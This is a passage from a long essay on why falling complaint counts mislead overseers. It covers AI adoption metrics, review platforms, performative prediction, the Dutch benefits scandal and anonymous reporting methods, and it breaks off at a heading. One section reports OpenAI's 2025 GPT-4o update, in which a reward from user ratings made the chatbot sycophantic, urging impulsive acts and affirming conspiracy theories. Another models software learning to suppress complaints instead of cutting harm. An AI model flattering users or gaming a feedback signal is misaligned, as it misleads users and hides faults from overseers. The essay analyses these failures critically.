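Amazon has tried to make this kind of criticism safe. On 27 October 2026 it published new guidance for its software engineers, which *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduced. If an engineer's work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, the memo says, "that is a finding, not a failing". According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the memo asks her to write down why, share the explanation with her peers and take it to her manager.

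The memo also calls measures such as token counts deeply flawed, but says Amazon is keeping them because they have so far correlated with the results it cares about. It advises managers to look at teams at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to understand why they aren't using AI well, and at the 90th to check whether heavy use is producing results. It warns that teams and individuals who don't adopt AI are falling behind. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) notes that the memo doesn't say whether the counts affect formal reviews or promotions.

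Suppose an engineer finds that the tool keeps breaking an old payments program, so she stops using it there and reports the problem, as the memo asks. Her token count falls, perhaps into the bottom tenth. In the courier's inequality, s is her estimate of the chance that speaking up will harm her. The memo's promise lowers s, but the attention to low users raises it again. In a consultant's commentary, *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, Neely (2026) asks whether the person reading the data can tell resistance from information. A manager who asks low users what went wrong, and believes them, might learn more from them than from anyone else.

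Some Amazon employees evidently doubt that they can safely limit their use of AI. One told the newsletter Big Technology that they would be placed in Focus, the company's performance management tool, if they didn't use AI for their documents and their teammates did. More than 1,000 Amazon employees have signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter*, which demands a more responsible rollout. A company would find it harder to punish a thousand people than one engineer, but a general letter is unlikely to mention the payments program.

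An employer could instead reward finished work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, with AI models playing both the employee and the coding assistant. When they told the "employee" to keep asking for more work, the assistant used about 21,100 tokens per software repair and fixed 48.8% of the problems. When they told it to get a correct result cheaply, the assistant used 9,400 tokens and fixed 48.2%. On the hardest problems, however, the success rate fell from 39.8% to 25.0%, so some of the extra use was worthwhile.

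Those simulated employees followed instructions, and people paid for results might behave differently. Still, an engineer paid for working code has no reason to fake her use of AI, and she has a reason to complain about a tool that slows her down. Xu and colleagues would also fine employees who approve faulty work. The fines should make employees check more carefully before approving work, but anyone who discovered a fault afterwards would have a reason to hide it.

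The medical-device company could have measured withheld criticism by counting how many of the people affected by a known fault reported it, as a delivery company can after a server failure. If the assistant had given salespeople an outdated price, the company could see from the query logs who had received it. A lower report rate in branches with the higher target would suggest that pressure to use the tool discouraged criticism of it, although salespeople rushing to finish 200 queries might just not have read the answer.

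## How missing complaints mislead overseers and learning systems

A company can calculate the report rate only for faults it already knows about. For unknown faults, it has only the total number of complaints, which can fall while the harm grows.

### One count and two unknown rates

Suppose a system makes decisions about N people in a month. It wrongs a share h of them (the harm rate), and a share r of those people tell the overseer (the report rate). Some people whom the system treated correctly also complain, and f is their share (the false-report rate). The overseer should expect this many complaints:

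expected complaints = N·[h·r + (1 − h)·f]

The table works this out for 10,000 couriers before and after a company introduces a score. The rates are invented, and f is zero.

| | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate (h) | 5% | 10% |
| Report rate (r) | 20% | 6% |
| Couriers wronged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Complaints | 100 | 60 |
| Wronged couriers who say nothing | 400 | 940 |

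Harm has doubled, but complaints have fallen by 40%. A manager who sees only the complaints would think the system had improved.

From the 60 complaints, the manager can work out only that the harm rate h multiplied by the report rate r is 0.6%. The harm and report rates could be 10% and 6%, 3% and 20%, or 60% and 1%. More monthly totals don't help, because each month adds one equation and two unknowns, but the manager can narrow the range with outside knowledge about r. If the manager has good reason to think that between 5% and 20% of wronged couriers complain, the manager can conclude that the harm rate is between 3% and 12%.

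Complaints can also fall for a good reason, because a score may discourage false ones. If h stays at 5% and r at 20% while f drops from 1% to 0.2%, the total falls from 195 to 119, or 39%. The manager sees almost the same fall as in the table, although the system wrongs the same number of people as before and they are just as likely to report it.

### Estimating the people who said nothing

One way to separate the two rates is to compare reports from two people who saw the same event. Suppose 100 sales go wrong, and both the buyer and the seller know it. Half the buyers and 40% of the sellers report the problem, independently of each other. The platform receives 50 reports from buyers and 40 from sellers, including 20 sales that both reported. Buyers therefore reported 20 of the 40 sales that sellers reported, which suggests that buyers report half of all problems. If their 50 reports are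 half the total, there were 100 bad sales, including 30 that nobody reported.

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, applied a more elaborate version of this idea to 51,062 eBay rare-coin auctions from 2002, when buyers and sellers could still rate each other. Buyers left a comment after 68% of the sales, and 99% of those comments were positive.

The basic model assumes that each trader has a good, mediocre or bad experience and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. Each side can therefore leave positive, neutral or negative feedback or none, which gives 16 possible combinations per sale. The model has 15 unknowns, including how often each experience occurs and how often traders report it. Dellarocas and Wood looked for the values that best explained how often each combination appeared. A second version also used the timing of feedback, since bad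 deals usually take longer to settle. It produced these estimates for buyers:

| Buyer's experience | Share of sales | Chance of reporting it if the seller has not yet commented |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

About 21% of sales disappointed the buyer, but only 1% of buyers' comments were neutral or negative. Almost all the missing criticism was mild. The 79% estimate for very dissatisfied buyers is rough because there were few of them, and the true figure could plausibly be from 52% to 97%.

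The order of comments also gave evidence that buyers feared retaliation. Each seller could rate a buyer only once, so a seller who had already left praise could no longer retaliate with a bad rating. After receiving praise, very dissatisfied buyers were about 2.5 times as likely to post a negative comment at any given moment, while mildly dissatisfied buyers were less likely to criticise, apparently to return the favour.

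The method fails if people lie. Many customers round up their ratings, and the model would count a disappointed buyer who posts praise as satisfied. The true share of disappointed buyers could therefore be higher than 21%. Some disappointed buyers had also misunderstood how eBay works, so the sellers were not always at fault.

The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed a simpler measure in 2015. eBay calculated a seller's score as positive ratings divided by all ratings. Nosko and Tadelis divided positive ratings by all sales, so a sale with no rating lowered the seller's score. Suppose two sellers each have 90 positive ratings and no negative ones, but one made 100 sales and the other 150. Both would score 100% under eBay's method, but 90% and 60% under the new one. In an experiment, eBay moved sellers with high scores on the new measure up the search results for randomly chosen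 buyers, and those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again.

The experiment is good evidence that buyers' silence on eBay carried information. But silence was informative because most satisfied buyers left praise, which made silence unusual. Hardly anyone writes to a support desk to say that the map is correct, so a courier's silence gives the company much less information. Sellers who knew that silence counted against them might also pester buyers for praise, which would change what silence meant.

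### More reviews, weaker warnings

An overseer who worries about silence can ask people for feedback. On 30 October 2019, Valve's PC games store, Steam, began asking players to review games they had recently played. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied the effect in 21.6 million reviews of 315 games.

Valve doesn't publish when the prompt appears, but a sudden jump in reviews at three hours of play showed when the first one does. Chen and colleagues compared reviews written just before and just after three hours of play. The two groups were about equal in size before the launch, but afterwards the second was 4.25 times as large as the first. About 96% of the added reviews were positive.

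All this praise made the score less sensitive to new complaints. Suppose a game has 85 positive reviews and 15 negative ones, for a score of 85%. A faulty update brings in 25 more negative reviews, and the score drops to 68%. If a prompt had already added 290 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, the score would have started at about 94%, and the same 25 complaints would have lowered it only to 88%. Steam's labels change at 95, 80, 70, 40 and 20% positive, so the game drops two labels without the prompted reviews and keeps its label with them.

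Chen and colleagues measured this with downturns, which they defined as months when the score from players with under two hours of play fell at least ten points below its recent level. A label based on reviews from the fourth hour of play would have dropped in 42% of downturns before the launch, but only 12% afterwards. For reviews from the third hour, which the prompt had not yet reached, the share fell only from 47% to 41%. The sample had only 72 downturns before the launch and 32 after it, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

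Taken together, the reviews showed no detectable loss of information compared with the unprompted ones. Each added review responded less to change, but the larger number of reviews largely made up for this. A platform that starts prompting therefore needs new thresholds for its warnings and may have to accept more false alarms. In a reconstruction of Steam's public score after the launch, the label dropped in 9% of downturns and in 3% of calm months. A more sensitive rule caught 27% of downturns but also raised an alarm in 10% of calm months.

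### When a system learns to avoid complaints

A company can set a target of fewer complaints, either for its managers or for software that tests changes and keeps the ones that work. Such software can meet the target by lowering h in the equation, which means wronging fewer people, or by lowering r, which means making people less likely to report being wronged.

Suppose the company with 500 wronged couriers and 100 complaints tests two changes. Better maps cut the harm rate from 5% to 4%, leaving 400 wronged couriers and 80 complaints. Moving the complaint button two menus deeper doesn't change the harm rate but cuts the report rate from 20% to 12%, so there are still 500 wronged couriers but only 60 complaints. Software that compares only complaint counts will select the second change, even if nobody at the company wanted to silence anyone.

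Software that learns to reduce complaints can also move harm towards people who seldom complain. Suppose half of the company's 10,000 couriers report 30% of the wrongs they suffer, and the other half, who depend more on the app, report 5%. At a harm rate of 5%, the company gets about 88 complaints from 500 wronged couriers. The software then learns to give the first group better routes and the second group worse ones, which changes their harm rates to 2% and 10%. Complaints fall to 55, but the number of wronged couriers rises to 600. An audit of both groups would be needed to catch this shift in harm. These cases are invented.

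Matias and Wright describe a similar pattern in advertising. People long excluded from certain jobs or homes may stop responding to adverts for them. The software treats this as a lack of interest and may stop showing them such adverts.

### Predictions that change the data

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem and analysed it mathematically in a 2020 paper, *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the behaviour it predicts. For example, a credit score can change how people borrow. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that such a prediction can make itself wrong or bring about the result it predicted.

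Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model in use. When a company retrains its model, it is therefore learning from behaviour that its previous model helped to produce:

next model = the model with the smallest average error on data produced under the current model

A model is performatively stable if retraining produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining eventually reaches a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and people's behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model.

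Suppose a company forecasts next month's complaints and staffs its support desk to match. With fewer staff, replies take longer and more couriers give up on complaining. The number of complaints follows this invented rule:

complaints = 20 + 0.6 × forecast

The system wrongs 500 couriers every month. In the first month the company forecasts 100 complaints and receives 80, so it forecasts 80 for the second month and receives 68. It receives about 61 in the third month, and the number keeps falling towards 50, where the forecast is exactly right because 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50. The company then receives half as many complaints as it first forecast, but the system still wrongs 500 couriers a month.

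In the selective labels problem, a lender has no outcome data for the applicants it rejected. Here, the company records every complaint correctly, but its own forecast has reduced the number people make.

A model can also look accurate for the people in its data and be wrong about everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when predictions affect an app's existing users, its potential users, or both. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. For example, a platform might predict that couriers will accept a new score, and those who stay might tick "satisfied" to be safe. Its data would then confirm the prediction, although other couriers had left or decided not to join. Rodemann and colleagues also found that the more a model's predictions change the world, the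 less the model can learn from it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, reports that the authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. Officials called parents fraudsters over minor errors such as a missing signature and made them repay tens of thousands of euros, according to a BBC report reproduced in Statewatch's *Netherlands* (2021).

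A parliamentary committee found that the authority's risk models picked out single mothers and ethnically diverse parents, and that the authority then checked them much more often, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). Extra checks find more errors, which can make the checks seem justified even if the group is no riskier. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents make paperwork errors equally often, in 10% of claims. If officials check half of the first group and a twentieth of the second, they will find about 50 errors in the first and five in the second. Judged only by the number of errors found, the first group will look ten times as risky.

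Parents had little chance of correcting the authority. The committee's report (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024) concluded that the legislature had limited people's access to justice and that the administrative courts had ignored the devastating results of policies they knew about.

But the government did receive warnings. *Unprecedented injustice*, the Dutch House of Representatives' report of an earlier inquiry, traces them back to August 2013, when officials at the social affairs ministry pointed out that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. Letters to the minister followed, and the National Ombudsman published a critical report in 2017. The tax authority's junior staff also knew what was happening to parents, but their warnings were ignored, according to DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020).

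In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had stopped benefits illegally and should compensate some parents. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that officials discussed the memo but did nothing, and that it became public only in 2020, after members of parliament asked questions. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The scandal is therefore weak evidence that scores silence people. Some parents may well have kept quiet because they feared the authority, but more complaints would not have helped much while senior officials were ignoring the ones they already had. The scandal is much better evidence that a fault can last for years after an overseer hears about it.

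Nobody still knows exactly how many people the authority harmed. The government first expected to compensate several thousand victims but ended up paying 44,000 people. NL Times (2026) reports that, according to a newspaper's sources, at least 20,000 of them were not victims and officials had warned about this too. If the sources are right, at most 24,000 were victims, which is close to Bouwmeester's estimate, though the two figures may not count the same people. When an authority ignores complaints for years, it also loses the chance to check each one while the evidence is fresh.

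### A flattering chatbot with good ratings

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes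 prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

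Users soon began posting complaints online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes posts in which the chatbot encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

The episode shows only how counted feedback can miss a fault. It isn't evidence of a chilling effect, because OpenAI wasn't scoring its users and they had no reason to fear giving a thumbs-down. In the equation, r was low because someone who has just heard that their business plan is brilliant doesn't feel wronged and may well click thumbs-up. Training on those clicks then rewards the flattery. The testers' remarks and the users' posts were more useful because people could describe a problem that OpenAI had not thought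 to measure.

### Governments that worried when complaints fell

Some overseers have treated a fall in complaints as bad news. In *What the Party Wanted to Know* (2014), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov examines the letters of complaint that Bulgarians sent to the communist authorities, often about everyday matters such as housing. Officials counted and analysed the letters and reported on them to the party's leaders.

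Someone who writes to the authorities about a leaking roof thinks the authorities might repair it. Dimitrov argues that the number of complaints therefore also measured trust, and that a fall could mean people had stopped expecting an answer. In the courier's inequality, this would be a fall in q, the chance that complaining helps. Complaints in Bulgaria fell in the years before communist rule collapsed in 1989.

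Bulgaria's collapse is only one case, so it can't show that falling complaints usually predict collapse, and the country was changing in many other ways at the time. Fewer letters about leaking roofs could also mean that fewer roofs leak, but an overseer can check by inspecting some. If as many leak as before, people have probably lost confidence in the repair service or become afraid to write.

These governments also had secret police and informers, who gathered information whether or not citizens wanted to give it. Party leaders still found the letters useful, which is relevant to whether a modern company could do without complaints if it watched its system closely enough.

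### Can logs, audits and monitoring replace complaints?

Unlike complaints, automatic records don't depend on anyone's courage or free time, and they cover people who would never write to a support desk. If an app crashes or pays a courier late, its logs can show how often this happened and to whom. But, like scores, automatic records miss whatever nobody designed them to capture, such as the closed bridge.

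A random audit can measure the harm rate directly. Suppose the company with 10,000 couriers picks 500 at random, examines how the system treated them, and finds that it wronged 50. The estimated harm rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. This rules out the old rate of 5%, even though complaints have fallen from 100 to 60. An audit is therefore much better than a complaint count for estimating how common a known kind of harm is.

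The auditors still have to recognise the harm. If they check only whether the software followed its own rules, they will approve every decision to send a courier over the bridge. They could interview the 500 couriers, but they would again depend on honest answers. Some survey methods can protect people, though, by hiding individual answers.

Automated monitoring looks for unusual patterns in more data than people could read. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups conversations with the chatbot Claude, which can reveal unexpected uses. Dai and colleagues point out that a record of all conversations gives different information from reports by people who think something went wrong. A conversation in which a chatbot confidently gives bad legal advice may look normal until the user loses in court and reports the bad advice.

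Monitoring can also track the wrong signal. Chen and colleagues examined 143 failures that game developers had acknowledged in their own announcements, such as outages and lost progress. The score from Steam reviews written in a player's first two hours with a game didn't fall around these failures, before or after the prompt arrived, although these reviews seem a natural early warning because their writers are most like new customers. The score from all reviews fell by 1.0 point before the prompt and 2.9 points after it, compared with quiet periods in the same games. The 1.0-point drop was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 25 failures after the prompt's launch had enough reviews to use. But negative reviews became more frequent around failures in both periods, so complaints contained a warning that the early score didn't show.

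Public complaints also miss some faults. Dai and colleagues note that sycophancy affected nearly everyone who used ChatGPT and made for funny or alarming posts, so news of it spread quickly. A fault that affects few people and is dull to read about might never attract attention.

Complaints are most useful for rare harms. Suppose the system seriously wrongs one of the 10,000 couriers. A random audit of 500 has a 5% chance of including her. At a report rate of 20%, the company has a 20% chance of hearing from her, and she can explain what happened. If a score has cut the report rate to 6%, her complaint is hardly more likely than the audit to reveal the case.

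## Designing channels that people can use safely

A company that wants to hear about the closed bridge can change several terms in the courier's inequality. She expected to gain €20 by writing to the support desk, but the risk to her score would cost her €20 and the effort of writing another €5, so she stayed quiet. If the company halved the risk, her total cost would fall to €15 and she would write. Doubling the chance of a correction would persuade her too, because she would expect to gain €40. A form that took no effort would only let her break even.

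For a complaint to hurt her score, someone who controls the score has to find out that she complained and then lower it in response. Her 2% estimate could combine a 20% chance of discovery with a 10% chance of punishment after that. A company can therefore reduce the risk by hiding who complained, removing the penalty, or both.

### Hiding who complained

An anonymous form is enough for a report about the bridge, because an engineer can check a map without knowing who sent the message. The form protects people much less when the facts of the complaint identify them. If a courier reports that a dispatcher threatened her on Tuesday evening, and he spoke to nobody else that evening, he will know who complained.

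Hard garbling gives people cover even if someone leaks their answers. Software records a known share of answers as "yes" whatever people say, so no single "yes" proves that anyone complained. A survey about threats from managers could work like this:

1. The survey team chooses a share g, such as 20%, and its software picks that share of the survey records at random.
2. An interviewer explains this to each worker and then asks whether a manager has threatened them in the past year.
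3. The software enters "yes" in all the records it picked. In the others it enters the worker's real answer.
4. The team counts the recorded "yes" answers and removes the effect of the automatic ones.

If t is the share of workers who say yes and y is the recorded share, then y = g + (1 − g)·t. Rearranging gives

t = (y − g) / (1 − g)

If the software changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes" (g = 0.20) and 28% of the recorded answers are "yes" (y = 0.28), the share of workers who actually said yes, t, is 0.08 / 0.80, or 0.10. In a typical group of 100, ten workers say yes and 90 say no, and the software changes 18 of the 90 to "yes". A manager who steals the file sees 28 names with a "yes" and knows that only ten of them, or 36%, accused him. If g were 1%, he would see about 11 names and could be fairly sure of each one.

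Staying silent also becomes less safe, because a worker who answers "no" still has a 20% chance of being recorded as a "yes". This makes speaking up less dangerous by comparison, but it also puts people who have nothing to report at risk.

### A test in two garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. Interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers from two of its plants outside working hours and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to either direct questions or garbling, which set two in every ten answers to "yes".

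| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes in the ordinary survey | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Increase due to garbling | 4.5 points | 4.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Estimated share saying yes under garbling | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Had already told the company | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The estimated shares pool every version of the survey that used garbling, so they aren't exact sums of the two rows above them. The bottom row comes from workers who were asked directly, answered yes, and said they had also used one of the company's own channels.

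Dividing the bottom row by the one above it gives a rough estimate of the report rate, which overseers rarely know. The result suggests that the company had heard from about 27% of the workers whose supervisors threatened them, 17% of those whose supervisors physically harassed them, and 24% of those whose supervisors sexually harassed them. Some harassed workers presumably said no even under garbling, so the true rates are probably lower.

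Workers had to understand an unusual procedure, and they averaged less than seven years of schooling. Before the sensitive questions, 8.8% of those in the garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. Even when Boudreau and colleagues counted all of these workers as having said no, the increases were between 3.6 and 3.8 points. They also asked everyone one sensitive question without garbling, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, and the two groups answered it alike. That suggests workers were responding to the garbling, not simply trusting the interviewer more.

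Some of the doubt remains, because the script for the garbling group also assured workers that the system made it safe to report an issue. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a follow-up study, makes the assurances in the two scripts more alike and compares garbling rates of 1% and 20% among 5,377 workers. If workers respond to how much protection garbling gives them, more of them should report harassment at the 20% rate. Similar results at both rates would be harder to interpret, since some workers may value any protection at all. According to the plan, garbling also raised reports in two further surveys of garment workers.

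False reports are a worry, since a worker who wants a supervisor's job could use the cover of garbling to accuse him. In the 2023 experiment, workers with enough schooling for promotion did not respond to garbling more consistently than others, which is some evidence against this. The follow-up survey provides a better check because the researchers ask about fatal accidents at the factory and can compare the answers with newspaper reports. A rise in reported accidents under garbling would suggest that the method creates false reports.

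Garbling also depends on the people who run it. One interviewer in the experiment did not follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers dropped all 101 of her interviews.

To make their estimates more precise, the researchers fixed the number of automatic answers in each batch instead of leaving it to chance. This requires special care in small teams because it can reveal that someone complained. If a manager knows that exactly one of his five workers has an automatic "yes" and sees two "yes" answers in the file, he knows that at least one worker really complained.

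The main drawback is for the victim, because the company learns how common harassment is but not who needs help. It also can't fairly dismiss a supervisor over a "yes" that software may have entered. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as sending the supervisor to training or moving the worker to another team. Garbling also needs a yes-or-no question that someone has thought of in advance, so it would not have found the bridge.

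### Acting on a complaint without exposing it

An investigation can reveal that someone complained even if nobody leaks a file. If inspectors visit a team only after a complaint, the manager can infer a complaint from every visit, and he can threaten to punish his workers for it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014) as a game between an overseer, a possible wrongdoer and a witness. They showed that, to succeed, the overseer has to weaken the link between complaints and action. This means sometimes stepping in without a complaint and sometimes not acting on one.

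They advise getting people to complain first, and then enforcing more without making each intervention more revealing. Suppose inspectors visit 10% of the teams with a complaint and 2% of the teams without one, so a complaint makes a visit five times as likely. Once complaints are coming in, the company can raise the rates to 50% and 10%. It then acts on far more complaints, but a visit is still only five times as likely after one, so a manager who sees an inspector learns no more than before about whether someone complained.

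The drawbacks are that the company visits teams where nothing is wrong, and that half of the people who complain still see nothing happen. That may be tolerable for a routine inspection, but it would be much harder to defend to someone who had reported an assault.

### When respondents roll the die themselves

Garbling developed from randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In one common version, the respondent rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. She says yes if it lands on 1 or 2, whatever the truth, and answers honestly otherwise. If 40% of people say yes, about a third of all respondents said yes because of the die, and the formula gives the share whose true answer is yes as t = (0.40 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 10%.

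Respondents don't have to trust the survey software, because they control the die, but they can also ignore it. A frightened worker who rolls a 1 may say no to be safe. If half the people who roll 1 or 2 do that, the share of yes answers falls to about 23%, and the formula gives an impossible harm rate of −15%. Saying yes also becomes less safe, because fewer of the yes answers are due to the die, and if everyone ignored it, each yes would be an open accusation.

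In theory, then, randomised response works no better than a direct question where people fear retaliation. In laboratory experiments reported in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder (2024) found that hard garbling worked better than direct questions, as they expected, but that randomised response also did better than the theory predicted. Participants moved closer to the predicted behaviour when they could learn from other people's experience. False accusations caused a small but persistent bias in the estimates.

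Colleagues talk to one another, so a company that repeats its survey every few months should probably prefer hard garbling. Randomised response may suit a one-off survey by an organisation that respondents have no reason to trust.

### Waiting for a second complaint

In a reporting escrow, people give their complaints to a trusted intermediary, who keeps them secret until a set number name the same person or fault and then acts on them together. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed escrows for harassment complaints in 2012. Nobody has to be the first to accuse someone openly, and a manager who faces three accusers will find it harder to discredit or punish any one of them.

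An escrow that holds reports until enough people have filed them is more likely to release reports of faults that affect many people. Suppose fifty couriers use a bridge and each has a 10% chance of reporting a problem with it, independently of the others. An escrow that needs two reports will release them 97% of the time, and one that needs five will do so 57% of the time. Now suppose each of a manager's victims has a 40% chance of filing a complaint. An escrow that needs two complaints will release them 66% of the time if he has five victims and 16% of the time if he has two. If he has only one victim, it will never release the complaint.

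The Bangladeshi survey suggests that lone victims are common. When one worker on a team reported sexual harassment under garbling, the chance that a second did was only 8%. The chance was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring several victims would miss most cases. But they interviewed only about seven workers per team, and teams averaged 53 members. If 7.7% of a team that size would report sexual harassment, that is about four people, so an escrow open to the whole team could find more matches than the survey suggests.

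Offenders may also adapt. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) model a court that combines accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence, where conviction brings severe punishment. Offenders in the model act so that when one witness has something to report, another is less likely to. Witness reports can then become almost uninformative, and offences stay frequent. The model is about courts, but a harasser who knows that an escrow needs two accusers has a similar reason to stop at one victim.

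Evidence from real escrows is thin. Callisto, which runs one for survivors of sexual assault at American colleges, says that people in 49 states have created accounts since it opened to every college in 2023. Some of its matches involve three or more survivors who named the same person. Callisto offers matched survivors free, confidential advice on their legal options, and they decide whether to report. A count of matches can't show whether the escrow increased reporting, because some of these people might otherwise have gone to the police or the college.

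A trial in Bangladesh should give a better answer. Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres (2025) worked with Amader Kotha, an independent helpline for garment workers, and randomly assigned factories to have an escrow or not. By February 2025 they had trained workers in 167 factories. In 53, the escrow counted complaints of the same type from the same factory floor, which should help workers who worry about their reputation. In 52, it counted complaints about the same manager, which should help workers who fear that manager's retaliation. The other 62 had only the helpline. The funder, Evidence for Action, lists the grant as completed on its project page, *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being*, but gives no results there for the escrows.

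Escrows have other drawbacks besides missing lone victims. Someone whose complaint has no match gets no remedy and may wait for years, possibly while still working for the manager they accused. Two workers who want to be rid of a strict supervisor can meet a threshold of two by making up matching complaints. The intermediary also has to keep a file of names and accusations, so a leak could expose everyone waiting for a match.

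### Removing the other side's chance to retaliate

Online marketplaces have tried to protect critics without hiding their identities. Buyers in eBay coin auctions in 2002 seem to have feared retaliation from sellers, who could still give them bad ratings. In May 2008 eBay barred sellers from leaving neutral or negative feedback about buyers.

In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2016), the economists Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl studied the effects of the 2008 change. They measured service by the anonymous ratings that eBay had introduced in 2007, because buyers could give these without fear even before the change. These ratings rose after the change, especially for sellers whose ratings had been poor, and sellers did not leave eBay in greater numbers. Greater honesty alone is unlikely to have raised the ratings, so the most likely explanation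 is that sellers treated buyers better once buyers could criticise them openly.

Airbnb tested a milder change in 2014. Until then, a guest's review appeared as soon as she posted it, so a host who had not yet written his own could answer criticism with criticism. In the experiment, Airbnb hid some guests' and hosts' reviews of each other until both had written one or 14 days had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz, 2021) reports that these guests and hosts wrote more reviews, retaliated less and gave slightly lower ratings. However, the franker reviews did not detectably help the site weed out worse listings.

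Hiding reviews protects people only from retaliation that depends on reading them. The Uber driver who told a passenger to stop touching her got a low rating because of what she said to him in person. A ride-hailing company could discard ratings from any passenger whom the driver reports, but then a driver who had frightened a passenger could protect himself by reporting her first. Setting the rating aside until a staff member has heard both accounts would be safer, although it takes staff time and leaves the driver uncertain in the meantime.

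### Keeping complaints out of the score

A company that sets the score itself can keep complaints out of the data its scoring software uses. It would store support messages separately and prevent the staff who decide on deactivations from reading them. The people answering messages would not see the sender's score unless she was disputing it. A legal ban on retaliation can add protection, but a courier who has never heard of either safeguard will still think complaining is just as risky.

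Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies keep a public register, in plain language, of every algorithm that affects how they manage workers. The register would list the data and ratings behind each decision, where they came from and how much each one matters. A courier could then look up her booking score and see whether messages to the support desk are on the list.

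A score can indirectly penalize people for using a feedback channel even if that use isn't one of its inputs. Deliveroo's booking system had no input for strikes, but it still lowered strikers' statistics. A courier who spends half an hour in the support chat delivers fewer meals, so a score based on deliveries will fall.

The company can test whether complaining lowers couriers' scores by using a fault it already knows about. When a server failure logs out 400 couriers, the company could remind 200 of them, chosen at random, to report the failure. If more of the reminded couriers write in and their group's average score then drops below that of the other 200, complaining probably lowers scores. The reminder has to produce many extra reports, or the difference will be too small to see. Publishing a result that showed no penalty would give couriers a reason to believe the company's promise.

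Keeping complaints separate from scores also has drawbacks. Repeated claims that meals never arrived can reveal a customer who cheats, and Fiverr's count of disputes probably identifies some freelancers who do poor work. A company could let a fraud team read complaints about a specific suspicion without feeding all of them into everyone's score. Complete separation would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect, because a company has to connect a complaint to an account to restore lost points.

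### Making it easier to speak

In the Bangladeshi helpline trial, just training workers about the helpline raised calls about non-urgent problems, such as pay disputes and verbal abuse, by 44%. Calls about urgent problems, such as physical and sexual harassment, did not increase. Before the study, these had averaged 0.014 a month per factory, or about one call from each factory every six years. A modest increase would be hard to detect with so few calls, but the result is also consistent with workers needing more than a phone number when the danger is serious.

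A form that is easy for a courier to fill in is also easy for a bot, as the American credit bureaus found when software began to write disputes in bulk. The harm done by bulk messages depends on what the overseer has to check. A thousand messages about one bridge can be resolved by checking the map once, whether people or software wrote them, while a thousand disputes about different debts each need their own answer.

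An overseer can group similar messages and investigate the fault reported in each group. If 10,000 messages fall into 40 groups, checking 20 messages from each takes 800 checks and should show which groups concern a real fault. A message that resembles no other needs its own check, or the system will miss the rare, serious cases where complaints are most useful.

### Asking people instead of waiting

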